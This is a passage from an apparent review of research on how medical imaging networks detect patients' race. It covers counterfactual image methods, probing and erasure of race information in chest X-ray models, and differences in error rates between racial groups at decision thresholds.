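| ADNI | OASIS-3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | HCP | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| HCP | OASIS-3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| HCP | ADNI | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Anatomy predicts race well in every collection, including those the model was not trained on. Contrast predicts race to some extent within two of the three collections, but its accuracy mostly falls to chance in a new one, as expected of a cue that depends on local practice. Avci and colleagues conclude that demographic information in brain MRI comes mainly from anatomy, with a smaller contribution from acquisition that varies between sites.

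They acknowledge that the split is imperfect. A simple classifier given the redrawn anatomy could still pick the scan's source from 15 groups of scanners and protocols 42.5 percent of the time, against 6.7 percent by chance. The contrast numbers also predicted the volume inside the skull quite well ($R^2 = 0.81$, where 1 is perfect). Much of this is probably not leakage, because the stored settings gave 0.74 without any image. Different sites scan different kinds of people, so the settings carry some information about the person.

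Some of the figures are also uncertain. ADNI includes only 84 Black participants, and the anatomy model trained on OASIS-3 scored higher on ADNI (0.99) than the one trained on ADNI itself (0.82). The contrast models were smaller and simpler than the others, which may account for part of their disadvantage. But neither problem easily explains why the anatomy models transfer so consistently.

A model trained only on brain scans of young adults from HCP classified people aged 42 to 97 in OASIS-3 with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, so it can't have learned the cue from diseases of old age. Accumulated illness is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for brain scans, which agrees with the absence of an age trend in chest X-rays. Differences that arise early in life remain a possible explanation.

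The researchers had also removed the skull and scalp from every scan before training. This took out the fat under the skin, a likely cue in the heart scans, so the anatomy models must have relied on the brain's size or shape. Avci and colleagues cite earlier reports that relative brain volume can differ between racial and ethnic groups, but they did not test volume or any single structure on its own. They also do not report matching Black and White participants by sex, health or education.

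## Generated images and written descriptions of the difference

The tests of build, disease and scanner settings all began with a researcher's guess about what the network detects. Software can also suggest these guesses. In one method, an image generator alters an X-ray until the race classifier's prediction changes, and researchers ask people what is different about the image. In another, a language model compares two large sets of X-rays and describes how they differ.

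The altered X-ray is a counterfactual image, a picture of how the original would have to differ for the classifier to answer differently. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original and $c'$ the other label, the generator looks for

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') = c' \text{ and } x' \text{ looks real}$$

where $d$ measures how far the two images differ. In an early version, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, pasted a region from a second photograph into the first to push the classifier towards the second photograph's label. Newer methods redraw the whole image.

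The requirement that $x'$ looks real is important because changes too faint to see can often flip a classifier's answer. A viewer learns nothing from an image altered this way, which is called an adversarial example. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) explains that a counterfactual image must be realistic and preserve the meaning of the original, as well as change the classifier's answer.

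### Google's four steps

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) applied the idea to eight tasks in eye photographs and chest X-rays, including predicting race. They describe a four-step method.

They first trained a ResNet-50 on X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-CXR data. It distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.961 and also predicted sex and whether the patient was over 60. They then froze this classifier, $C$.

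Next they trained a generator called StylEx. An encoder $E$ compresses an X-ray $X$ into a short list of numbers, and a generator $G$ redraws the X-ray from that list. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{adv} + 0.1\,L_{rec} + 0.1\,L_{cls}, \qquad L_{cls} = \text{KL}\big(C(X),\, C(G(E(X)))\big)$$

The first loss term, $L_{adv}$, is high when another network can tell the redrawn image from a real one. The second, $L_{rec}$, is high when the redrawn image differs from the original. The third, $L_{cls}$, measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the two images diverge. It penalises leaving out a faint detail that only the classifier responds to, which an ordinary generator could do.

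The third step is an automatic search. The generator has 5,952 internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of the picture. The researchers discarded the first 2,048 because they tended to produce coarse and often unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's probability shifted by more than 0.15. A setting passed if this happened in roughly 10 percent of the images of both classes, or 20 percent of one, and the shifts were consistently in the same direction. The researchers adjusted the cutoff by hand so that about ten settings remained per classifier, including nine for race.

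Finally, a panel of seven reviewed the results: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, and specialists in fields such as epidemiology and human-computer interaction. They watched animations in which one attribute grew and shrank while the classifier's prediction changed. The radiologist described what was changing, and the others suggested why it might be linked to the label.

The method recovered cues that doctors already knew, such as an enlargement of the heart's left ventricle in the images it generated for a classifier of abnormal chest X-rays. It also exposed an unexpected confounder. A classifier that detects low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave higher scores when the generator thickened the eyeliner. The same change raised the predicted probability that the patient was a woman, and women tend to have lower haemoglobin.

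### Three cues for race

The panel discussed three of the nine attributes for race.

| Change that raised the score for "Black" | Explanation the panel considered | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ribs, shoulder blades, upper arm bones or spine stand out more | Higher average bone density | Cause unknown |
| Collarbones sit lower relative to the tops of the lungs | Different mix of front and back views | Likely confounder |
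| Upper lungs look smaller | Less chronic lung disease, or less screening for it | Likely confounder |

The panel noted that nutrition, environment or other unmeasured factors could explain the known differences in average bone density. The generated images do not establish a difference in density. A bone stands out more when it is denser, but also when the tissue around it is darker, and Burns and colleagues had found more dark pixels and fewer bright ones in X-rays of Black patients. Separating the two explanations would require measuring bone density in the same patients.

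The panel considered two plausible explanations for the collarbone cue, but both predicted the opposite of what the classifier did. The first was that collarbones often appear higher on front-view (AP) X-rays, which hospitals usually take at the bedside. The panel expected more of these X-rays among Black patients, who have higher rates of hospitalization, so high collarbones should have raised the score for "Black", but they lowered it. The second was a curved spine, which can lower the collarbones and often accompanies weak bones.

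The dataset's mix of views fits better. Front views made up 68.9 percent of X-rays for Black patients, 75.9 percent for White patients, 72.1 percent for Asian patients and 66.1 percent for Hispanic patients. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report in Google's later account of the study that this imbalance matches the direction of the collarbone cue.

However, the imbalance is far too small to explain the classifier's performance. Back views account for 31.1 percent of the X-rays of Black patients and 24.9 percent of the rest. The view alone predicts race with an AUC of only 0.53, by the same calculation as for the imbalance between men and women. The two shares would have to differ by 92 percentage points for the view alone to reach 0.96. Collarbone position could carry more information than the view does, for example about posture or build, but the mix of views would not explain that additional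 information.

Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The panel cited some studies that found less COPD among Black people and others that found Black people are screened for it less. Unequal screening doesn't change anyone's lungs, so it could produce this cue only by affecting which patients get an X-ray. The panel also said there are no known racial differences in lung volume, and that variation in lung volume tends to follow social and environmental factors.

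### What the search left out

The search favoured changes that people could describe. One expert chose the three race attributes from the nine partly because they were visually clear and physiologically plausible. That is reasonable when a panel has limited time, but it selects against unfamiliar cues, and the race problem may involve one. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that for some attributes, the experts could see the change in the animation but could not clearly describe or explain it.

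The earlier decision to discard 2,048 settings may have mattered more. The overlap between patches of the X-ray had suggested a property that affects much of the image at once, such as build or exposure. The discarded settings made coarse changes, so they could have included such a cue. The researchers had good reason to distrust these settings, because a classifier's output for an unrealistic image means little.

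The size of the changes is another difficulty. If a setting follows a bell curve, only about 1 image in 16,000 lies four or more standard deviations from the average. A classifier may respond to a change that large but barely respond to the variation among real patients. The search therefore identifies attributes that can change the score, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to ordinary predictions.

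### Descriptions in words

*RadDiff* presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes in English what is more common in one of them. It samples 20 X-rays from each set, and a medical model called CheXagent writes a caption for each. A language model then uses the captions and images to propose differences. Another medical model, CheXzero, scores each proposed difference $c$ on the full sets $A$ and $B$:

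$$s_c = \underset{x \in A}{\text{mean}}\; v(x,c) \;-\; \underset{x \in B}{\text{mean}}\; v(x,c)$$

Here $v(x,c)$ is the similarity between CheXzero's numerical representations of the X-ray and of the phrase. The best proposals go back to the language model for further rounds, along with enlarged crops of the regions that seem to show them.

The researchers tested the system on 57 pairs of sets with known differences that radiologists had approved. Its top description scored 47 percent overall and 23 percent on the hardest pairs, while an older general-purpose system scored 2 percent overall. The top description is still often wrong, even for differences that radiologists routinely report.

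For the race experiment, the researchers trained a small vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients. It classified about 75 percent of the validation images correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They then kept only the X-rays from White and Asian patients to which the classifier assigned a probability above 0.95, and ran RadDiff on those two groups.

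The cues the system listed for White patients included implanted drug ports ending near the heart, breathing tubes at a particular height, large hiatal hernias (where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest), overinflated lungs and fluid around the lungs. Those for Asian patients included well-expanded lungs and normal findings, but also a small collapsed area of lung and a large mass. When comparing White with Black patients, the system again associated hernias, fluid and overinflated lungs with White patients.

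The paper gives no scores for these race cues, so readers can't tell whether they came close to the five best candidates in a worked example comparing normal with enlarged hearts, which scored between 0.815 and 0.846. Some of the race cues also conflict with each other. The list for White patients, compared with Black patients, includes both overinflated lungs and lower lung volumes.

Seven of the top ten descriptions for Asian patients emphasised normality, and none of those for White patients did. *RadDiff* interprets this as underdiagnosis of Asian patients and as support for its view that race prediction relies largely on confounders. The experiment doesn't support either claim well. The transformer predicted race and made no diagnoses, so it could not have underdiagnosed anyone. Unlike in their pneumonia experiment, the researchers did not balance the groups by age or sex, so the Asian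 patients in the sample may simply have been healthier or younger.

RadDiff also has no access to how the classifier reached its answers. It describes two groups of patients that the classifier separated confidently, and those groups can differ in many ways that the classifier does not use. If erasing the drug ports from the images lowered the classifier's confidence, that would be much better evidence that it used them.

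A more basic problem is that CheXagent and CheXzero describe X-rays in the terms of radiology reports, which cover devices, diseases and normal findings. Radiologists have no term for whatever conveys race, so a system built from their language will tend to return the devices and diseases that happen to differ. This may be why the results look procedural. The list's lack of an anatomical cue is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use one.

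The named diseases cannot account for most of the signal, because Gichoya and colleagues' network did just as well on X-rays with no recorded finding. Devices that few patients have are also weak cues. If 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of another had a drug port, the port would predict group membership with an AUC of 0.54.

### Changing race and repeating the diagnosis

Counterfactual images can also test whether a diagnostic model uses race. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, edited X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR so that a race classifier would label a patient recorded as White, for example, as Black or Asian. They then checked whether diagnostic models gave different diagnoses for the edited images.

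An encoder first compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers $z_0$. A second network $m$ finds a direction in which to shift these numbers so that they reveal less about race:

$$\tilde{z}_0 = z_0 + \lambda\,\frac{m(z_0)}{\lVert m(z_0)\rVert}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. Training adjusts the direction to minimise an estimate of the mutual information between $\tilde{z}_0$ and race. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then produces a new version of the image from $\tilde{z}_0$ and the requested race.

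The team tested 100 diagnostic models on each dataset, ten versions of each of ten network designs, for five conditions such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They used a statistical test to compare each model's outputs across versions of the same X-ray. To evaluate the test, they estimated the share of cases in which setting the race left a model's expected prediction unchanged. For models with a share below 0.8, the test detected dependence on race 96.3 percent of the time on CheXpert and 95.7 percent on MIMIC-CXR. For models at or above 0.8, the rates were 15.3 and 14.7 percent.

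For fluid around the lungs, every model fell below 0.8 on both datasets, so by this measure race affected more than a fifth of the cases. Ma and colleagues report how often the test flags a model, but not how many diagnoses changed from healthy to ill or the reverse, or which group the changes would harm.

The grading on real X-rays is also partly circular, because the share of unchanged predictions comes from the same generator as the test. If the generator accidentally alters signs of disease, both measures will show dependence on race. Artificial data provide better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer. On those data, the test flagged 96.1 percent of biased models and 22.0 percent of nearly unbiased ones. Some of the flags on nearly unbiased models may be correct, since those models can still have some dependence.

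The researchers ran several checks on the edited images.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| A race classifier assigns the requested race to the generated image | 89 to 94 percent of images |
| A new network separates real X-rays from redrawn ones, race unchanged | AUC 0.51 to 0.52 |
| A new network separates real X-rays of one race from images converted to that race | AUC 0.54 to 0.58 |
| A race classifier separates two groups, before and after one is converted to the other | AUC 0.96 to 0.98 before, 0.55 to 0.59 after |
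| New classifiers predict race from the compressed image, before and after the shift | AUC 0.79 to 0.89 before, 0.50 to 0.55 after |

These results are good evidence that the generator did more than fool one classifier. If it had only masked the original signal in a White patient's X-ray with invisible changes, a new network should have been able to distinguish such images from real X-rays of Black patients. With 5,000 images, the new network reached an AUC of only 0.56. A network of the same design learned to separate White from Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 using the same number of images.

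But none of the checks directly measures whether the patient's disease or anatomy stayed the same. A generated X-ray can look real and match the requested race but show a heart that differs from the patient's. The test for artefacts used only healthy patients, so it cannot show whether signs of disease remain after the edit. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may fail to separate race from other content, or may introduce anatomical changes that a diagnostic model misclassifies as disease. They recommend that radiologists examine the images, but report no such review.

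Correlated traits make the separation difficult even for a perfect generator. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, men account for a larger share of White patients' X-rays than of Black patients'. A generator that learns what X-rays of Black patients look like will also learn this imbalance, and its edits may make a chest look slightly more female. The same applies to age, the mix of views and the frequency of disease. If a diagnostic model changes its answer after an edit, it may be responding to one of these differences, sometimes correctly.

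Ma and colleagues publish pairs of images and maps of the pixels that differ. If their checks are right, each pair contains most of what a network needs to tell the groups apart, but they name no visible cue and describe the mechanism of race prediction as unclear.

### Nameable and sufficient cues

The Google panel found cues that people can describe, but did not test whether a model could predict race from those cues about as well as the original network does. Ma and colleagues' images may contain a signal that would let a model do this, but nobody has described such a signal.

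Drawing conclusions about a classifier from generated changes carries several risks, and researchers have safeguards against some of them. To avoid meaningless changes, *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) guides the generator with a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The resulting images look better, but they may partly reflect what the second classifier has learned. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only the original classifier's gradients, and it restricts the changes to regions that a saliency method marks as important. This restriction has the same weakness as heat maps when a cue is spread over the whole image.

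Even a realistic image may contain changes that had no effect on the classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) points out that many leading methods have no built-in way to show which visible changes influenced the decision. StylEx reduces this problem by changing one setting at a time, though a single setting can still alter several traits that often occur together in the training images.

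Counterfactual images are probably most useful for local shortcuts that people recognise. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, made highly localised edits to chest X-rays and used them to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a medical classifier. It is less certain whether such images help doctors. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves for future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models.

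Nobody appears to have measured how much of a race classifier's performance can be recovered from the cues named by the Google panel or RadDiff. The bell-curve calculation used for the nine patches can roughly estimate how strong each cue would need to be. Three independent and equally strong cues would each need an AUC of about 0.85 to produce a combined AUC of 0.961. Nine such cues, the number of attributes that passed Google's filter, would each need about 0.72. For comparison, body mass index reached 0.55.

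A direct measurement is possible. Researchers could measure collarbone height, lung size and the contrast of the bones in real X-rays, then see how well these numbers predict race in new patients. They could also weight the test patients so that a cue is equally common in both groups, and record how far the classifier's AUC falls. The share of its performance that the cue explains is then

$$\frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\text{AUC} - 0.5}$$

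A classifier predicted a patient's sex from magnified photographs of skin lesions with an AUC of 0.78. Seven named cues, including hair, age, redness and the presence of a ruler, explained about 44 percent of its performance above chance, and hair alone explained about 37 percent. Balancing all seven would leave an AUC of about 0.66. Pigmentation and gel on the skin explained almost nothing, although people had repeatedly seen both change between generated "male" and "female" images. Balancing a cue also removes anything correlated with it, so the 44 percent may include the effect of traits that nobody named.

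## Reading and erasing race inside the network

Researchers have also examined whether networks trained only to detect disease encode race, and whether their diagnoses depend on it. Most of the evidence comes from the activations that the encoder passes to the last layer.

Banerjee and colleagues first trained a DenseNet-121 to detect diseases in MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and trained a new last layer to predict race from its activations. On test patients, the resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black, 0.84 for White and 0.80 for Asian patients. A network trained to recognise individual patients gave similar results (0.83, 0.87 and 0.90).

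The team inferred that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The test supports at most the first claim, because the new layer was trained to detect race and the test did not use the original last layer, which makes the diagnosis.

### Two scores from the same activations

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, quoted this inference and rejected it. They argued that a diagnosis can ignore race even when it uses the very activations that reveal race. Suppose that a network has two activations, $h_1 = D + R$ and $h_2 = D - R$, where $D$ depends on disease and $R$ on race. Then

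$$\text{disease score} = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} = D, \qquad \text{race score} = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{2} = R$$

A new last layer could predict race perfectly from these activations even if changing $R$ would not change the disease score. A high AUC in the transfer test therefore doesn't show that the network uses race. A failure to predict race would be more informative, because the disease score is a weighted sum of the activations, and if it depended on race, another weighted sum could predict race too.

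The Imperial College London team also ran the transfer test on encoders that could not have learned about race from diagnosing a mixed group of patients. The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reports these AUCs for CheXpert.

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
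| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be read as accurately from an encoder never trained on X-rays as from one trained to detect disease in them, so learning to diagnose was not what made it readable. Even random weights preserved some of the signal, because an untrained network scrambles an image without destroying all the information in it.

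Banerjee and colleagues reported no such baselines, so it is unclear how much of their 0.86 came from training on disease. The figure also depends heavily on the set-up; Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 from a similar test on MIMIC-CXR.

### Three checks on use

The Imperial team then looked for signs that the disease networks used race, starting with the unequal error rates that had prompted the concern. On CheXpert, the network wrongly labelled 23 percent of Black patients' abnormal X-rays "no finding", compared with 20 percent for White patients. After the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease, the figure for Black patients fell to 20 percent. On MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 25 to 21 percent.

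Much of that disparity therefore came from who was in the test set. Even after resampling, however, the CheXpert network still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72 percent of cases) than in White patients (78 percent). Mislabelled training images or the network's use of race could cause such a difference.

For the second check, the team trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helped with diagnosis, adding the race labels might improve it, but the AUC for disease barely changed. That could also happen if an ordinary disease network already made full use of race. The researchers replied that race should then be as easy to predict from the ordinary network as from the combined one, whereas the AUC for race was about 0.17 lower in the ordinary network. This is a good argument against heavy reliance on race, but it can't rule out slight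 reliance.

Finally, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. In the combined network, the first direction mostly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Patients of different races had similar values along the disease direction. In the ordinary disease network, the first direction separated healthy from ill patients, and values along it differed little by race. However, Black patients differed from the others along the second direction and in their scores for fluid around the lungs. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their method could miss weak links.

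The same inspection gave a more worrying result for a foundation model, a large pretrained network whose activations developers feed into their own small classifiers. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They compared sex and racial groups along the three directions that mainly captured disease and found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons, against four of 12 for the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model were also 10.7 to 11.6 percent worse than their own average at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. These results make reliance on race more plausible, but the study didn't remove race to see whether the errors changed.

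### Probes and their controls

The new last layer in the transfer test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen activations. Given the list of activations $h$, it estimates the probability of an attribute as

$$p = \sigma(v \cdot h + c)$$

where training sets the weights $v$ and the constant $c$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $v$ define a direction in the space of activations. Patients who lie further along it get higher scores.

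A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

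$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

The control is imperfect because success on its meaningless labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. A study therefore also needs an untrained network for comparison.

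Control tasks transfer poorly to X-rays. In text, a probe can memorise a word's label in training and reuse it when the word recurs in testing. A properly split X-ray dataset has no patient in both the training and test sets, so if researchers shuffle race among patients, any probe should score about 0.5 on new ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this pattern in sequence models, where probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing and most probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect. With X-rays, shuffling would mainly reveal mistakes, such as putting images of one patient in both sets. The encoders trained on photographs or left untrained are more useful controls.

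### Removing race and measuring the loss

Researchers can test use by erasing an attribute from the activations, for instance by residualization. Let $X$ be the activations and $a$ the attribute, such as race. A linear regression predicts the activations from the attribute, and the researcher subtracts the prediction:

$$\tilde{X} = X - \hat{X}(a)$$

When the attribute has only two values, $\hat{X}(a)$ is essentially the average activation of the patient's group, so the subtraction gives both groups the same average. The researcher then trains a new disease classifier on $\tilde{X}$ and calculates

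$$\text{loss} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}(\tilde{X})$$

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 230,697 frontal X-rays from 60,518 MIMIC-CXR patients. They erased 24 attributes in turn: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each attribute, they measured the loss for ten X-ray findings and six pretrained networks, for 1,440 combinations in total. For race, they compared only Black and White patients.

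The last column of the table measures how strongly each attribute is linked to the ten findings, with zero meaning no link. It is the absolute value of the log odds ratio, averaged over the findings. The odds ratio compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute.

| Attribute | AUC for reading it | Loss after removal | Link with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
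| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.347 |
| Age | $R^2 = 0.555$ | 0.012 | 0.226 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 | 0.354 |
| Anemia | 0.672 | 0.009 | 0.282 |
| Race | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 0.237 |
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 | 0.091 |

Race was easier to read than heart failure, but removing it caused only a twelfth as much loss, and it ranked 14th of the 24 attributes on this measure. Sex was the easiest to read, and removing it caused almost no loss. An attribute's link with the findings explained 50.6 percent of the variation in losses. Among the yes-or-no attributes, readability explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The order of the attributes was nearly the same in all six networks.

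This is the best evidence that the readability of information inside a network is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, so erasing information about it also erases signs of the findings that the classifier detects. Much of what makes race readable seems to have no such connection with disease.

The original classifiers may have used race even though removing it barely reduced performance. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and as with retraining on altered images, the new classifier can make up for the missing information with whatever remains. This may have happened here. In the table, race is linked to the findings about as strongly as age is, yet removing it reduced performance only an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues explain that other illnesses largely account for the link between race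 and the findings. Information about those illnesses remains in the activations after race is removed, so a new classifier loses little even if the original relied on race.

The networks also differ from those that hospitals would normally use. Only one of the six encoders had been trained on chest X-rays. All six were frozen, so training could not reshape their activations to exploit race, as it can when the whole network is trained on diagnosis.

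### What survives erasure

After Kim and colleagues used a linear method to remove information about race, they trained a small neural network to detect it. The network reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.83 for linear probes before the removal. For sex, the AUC was 0.97. The linear method had evidently left some information about both attributes.

This is possible because two groups can have the same average and still differ. Suppose an activation is always 0 for one group and equally often $-1$ and $+1$ for the other. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe finds nothing, but a probe that ignores the sign separates the groups perfectly.

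Some of the 0.91 could come from the erasure procedure itself. Residualization subtracts a different amount depending on the patient's recorded race. If an activation is exactly zero in many X-rays, those zeros become one number for Black patients and another for White patients, and a nonlinear probe can tell them apart.

LEACE, another linear method, avoids this problem by applying the same rule to every patient's activations. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used it to erase race, sex and age together from activations on CheXpert X-rays. A nonlinear probe's AUC for race then fell from 0.80 to 0.67 in RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and from 0.68 to 0.59 in BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images. The AUC for sex in RAD-DINO hardly changed, from 0.998 to 0.994. The two studies used different patients and categories, so their results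 aren't directly comparable, but in both, linear erasure left some race information behind, though how much is uncertain.

Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear erasure on five attributes. Erasing race and sex again caused the smallest losses, each about a fifth of the loss for heart failure. With the linear method, the loss for race had been a twelfth of that for heart failure, so nonlinear information about race may contribute a little to the diagnoses. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which tested erasure on text, thoroughly removing a nonlinearly encoded attribute often means deleting much of the activation space, which can make the remainder less useful.

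Erasure also has a limit that better methods can't remove. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that when a disease and an attribute are associated, no method can remove all linear information about the attribute both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the disease. To see why, take any score that is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose that its average is $m_1$ in ill patients and $m_0$ in healthy ones, whatever their race. The difference in its average between two racial groups is then

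$$\Delta = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of each group who have the disease. If the shares differ, $\Delta$ can be zero only when $m_1 = m_0$, which means that the score no longer distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones.

In the Imperial team's MIMIC-CXR data, fluid around the lungs appears in 27 percent of White patients' X-rays and 16 percent of Black patients'. A perfect detector of this fluid would therefore predict whether a patient is White or Black with an AUC of 0.555, even if it responded to nothing else. Lowering that AUC to 0.5 would make the diagnosis less accurate or leave race predictable among patients with the same diagnosis.

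He and colleagues tested this on a different attribute in chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, which was the diagnosis in the experiment. After LEACE, a test on all patients together found less information about the tubes than the diagnosis alone would give. But the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

Researchers who claim to have erased race from a network should therefore report which probes failed, on which patients, and whether they also checked within each diagnosis. A linear probe score of 0.5 proves little by itself, because a fully trained linear probe scores 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit LEACE.

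### Networks that read race best

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the patient attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured how well a new last layer on each network could predict the attribute, and how much the network's error rates differed between groups. For diseases, this fairness gap was the difference in the share of cases missed, and for "no finding", the difference in the share of ill patients called healthy.

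Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, 0.82 for age in predicting "no finding", and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging networks use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it.

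These correlations are evidence, because a network that relied on race would need to encode it. But other differences between the networks could produce the same pattern. For example, older people have more heart disease, and their hearts look different. A network sensitive to these changes will predict age better and also give older and younger patients different scores, without estimating age as a separate step.

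The team also tried to remove the shortcuts. Some methods penalised a network when a second network could read the attribute from its activations. Another, GroupDRO, gave more weight during training to the group with the worst results. When detecting enlarged hearts, standard networks had a gap of 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Both kinds of method could close this gap with little loss of overall performance. Because GroupDRO does not target the encoding of the attribute, closing a gap does not prove that the encoding caused it.

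Equal performance in Boston often disappeared at other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Networks that encoded less about patients' demographics were often the fairest in new hospitals. Anne Trafton of MIT News reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that networks trained to discard group information were slightly fairer at new hospitals than those trained to protect the worst-off group. This is the study's best reason to think that encoding matters in practice.

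*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a foundation model with board-certified radiologists. The model encoded far more information about race than the radiologists could extract, and its errors differed more between groups than theirs did. Kim and colleagues examined CheXzero, the main model in that study, and found that using a linear method to remove information about race lowered its AUC by only 0.0013. But its AUC differed by an average of 0.059 between racial groups.

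Removing race didn't narrow such differences in Kim and colleagues' own six networks either. The average difference between the best and worst of four racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079.

### Ranking and thresholds

Kim and colleagues measured AUC, which depends only on how a network ranks patients, while Yang and colleagues measured errors at the threshold for flagging a patient.

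A network can treat groups differently at the threshold while its AUC hardly changes. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves, its AUC is 0.76, and a fifth of the patients are Black. If the classifier lowers every Black patient's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the ranking within each racial group stays the same and the overall AUC changes by less than 0.001. But a threshold that catches 80 percent of ill White patients will catch only 74 percent of ill Black patients.

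A clinically important effect is therefore possible even when the loss in AUC is 0.0015. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure that, unlike AUC, uses a threshold, and race again contributed almost nothing. But that measure still combined all patients, so it could miss errors shifting from one group to another.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined thresholds directly in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They trained 117 linear classifiers, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 chest X-ray findings, and gave each classifier a single threshold for all patients. Their test estimates how large a difference between groups chance alone would produce.

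| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant difference in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall. For example, among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical classifier gave false alarms on 13 percent of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 percent from White patients. It detected 50 percent of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients.

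The lack of significant differences in AUC is weaker evidence, because the test could miss moderate ones. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.046, which suggests that much of the 0.07 difference in Kim and colleagues' networks is noise.

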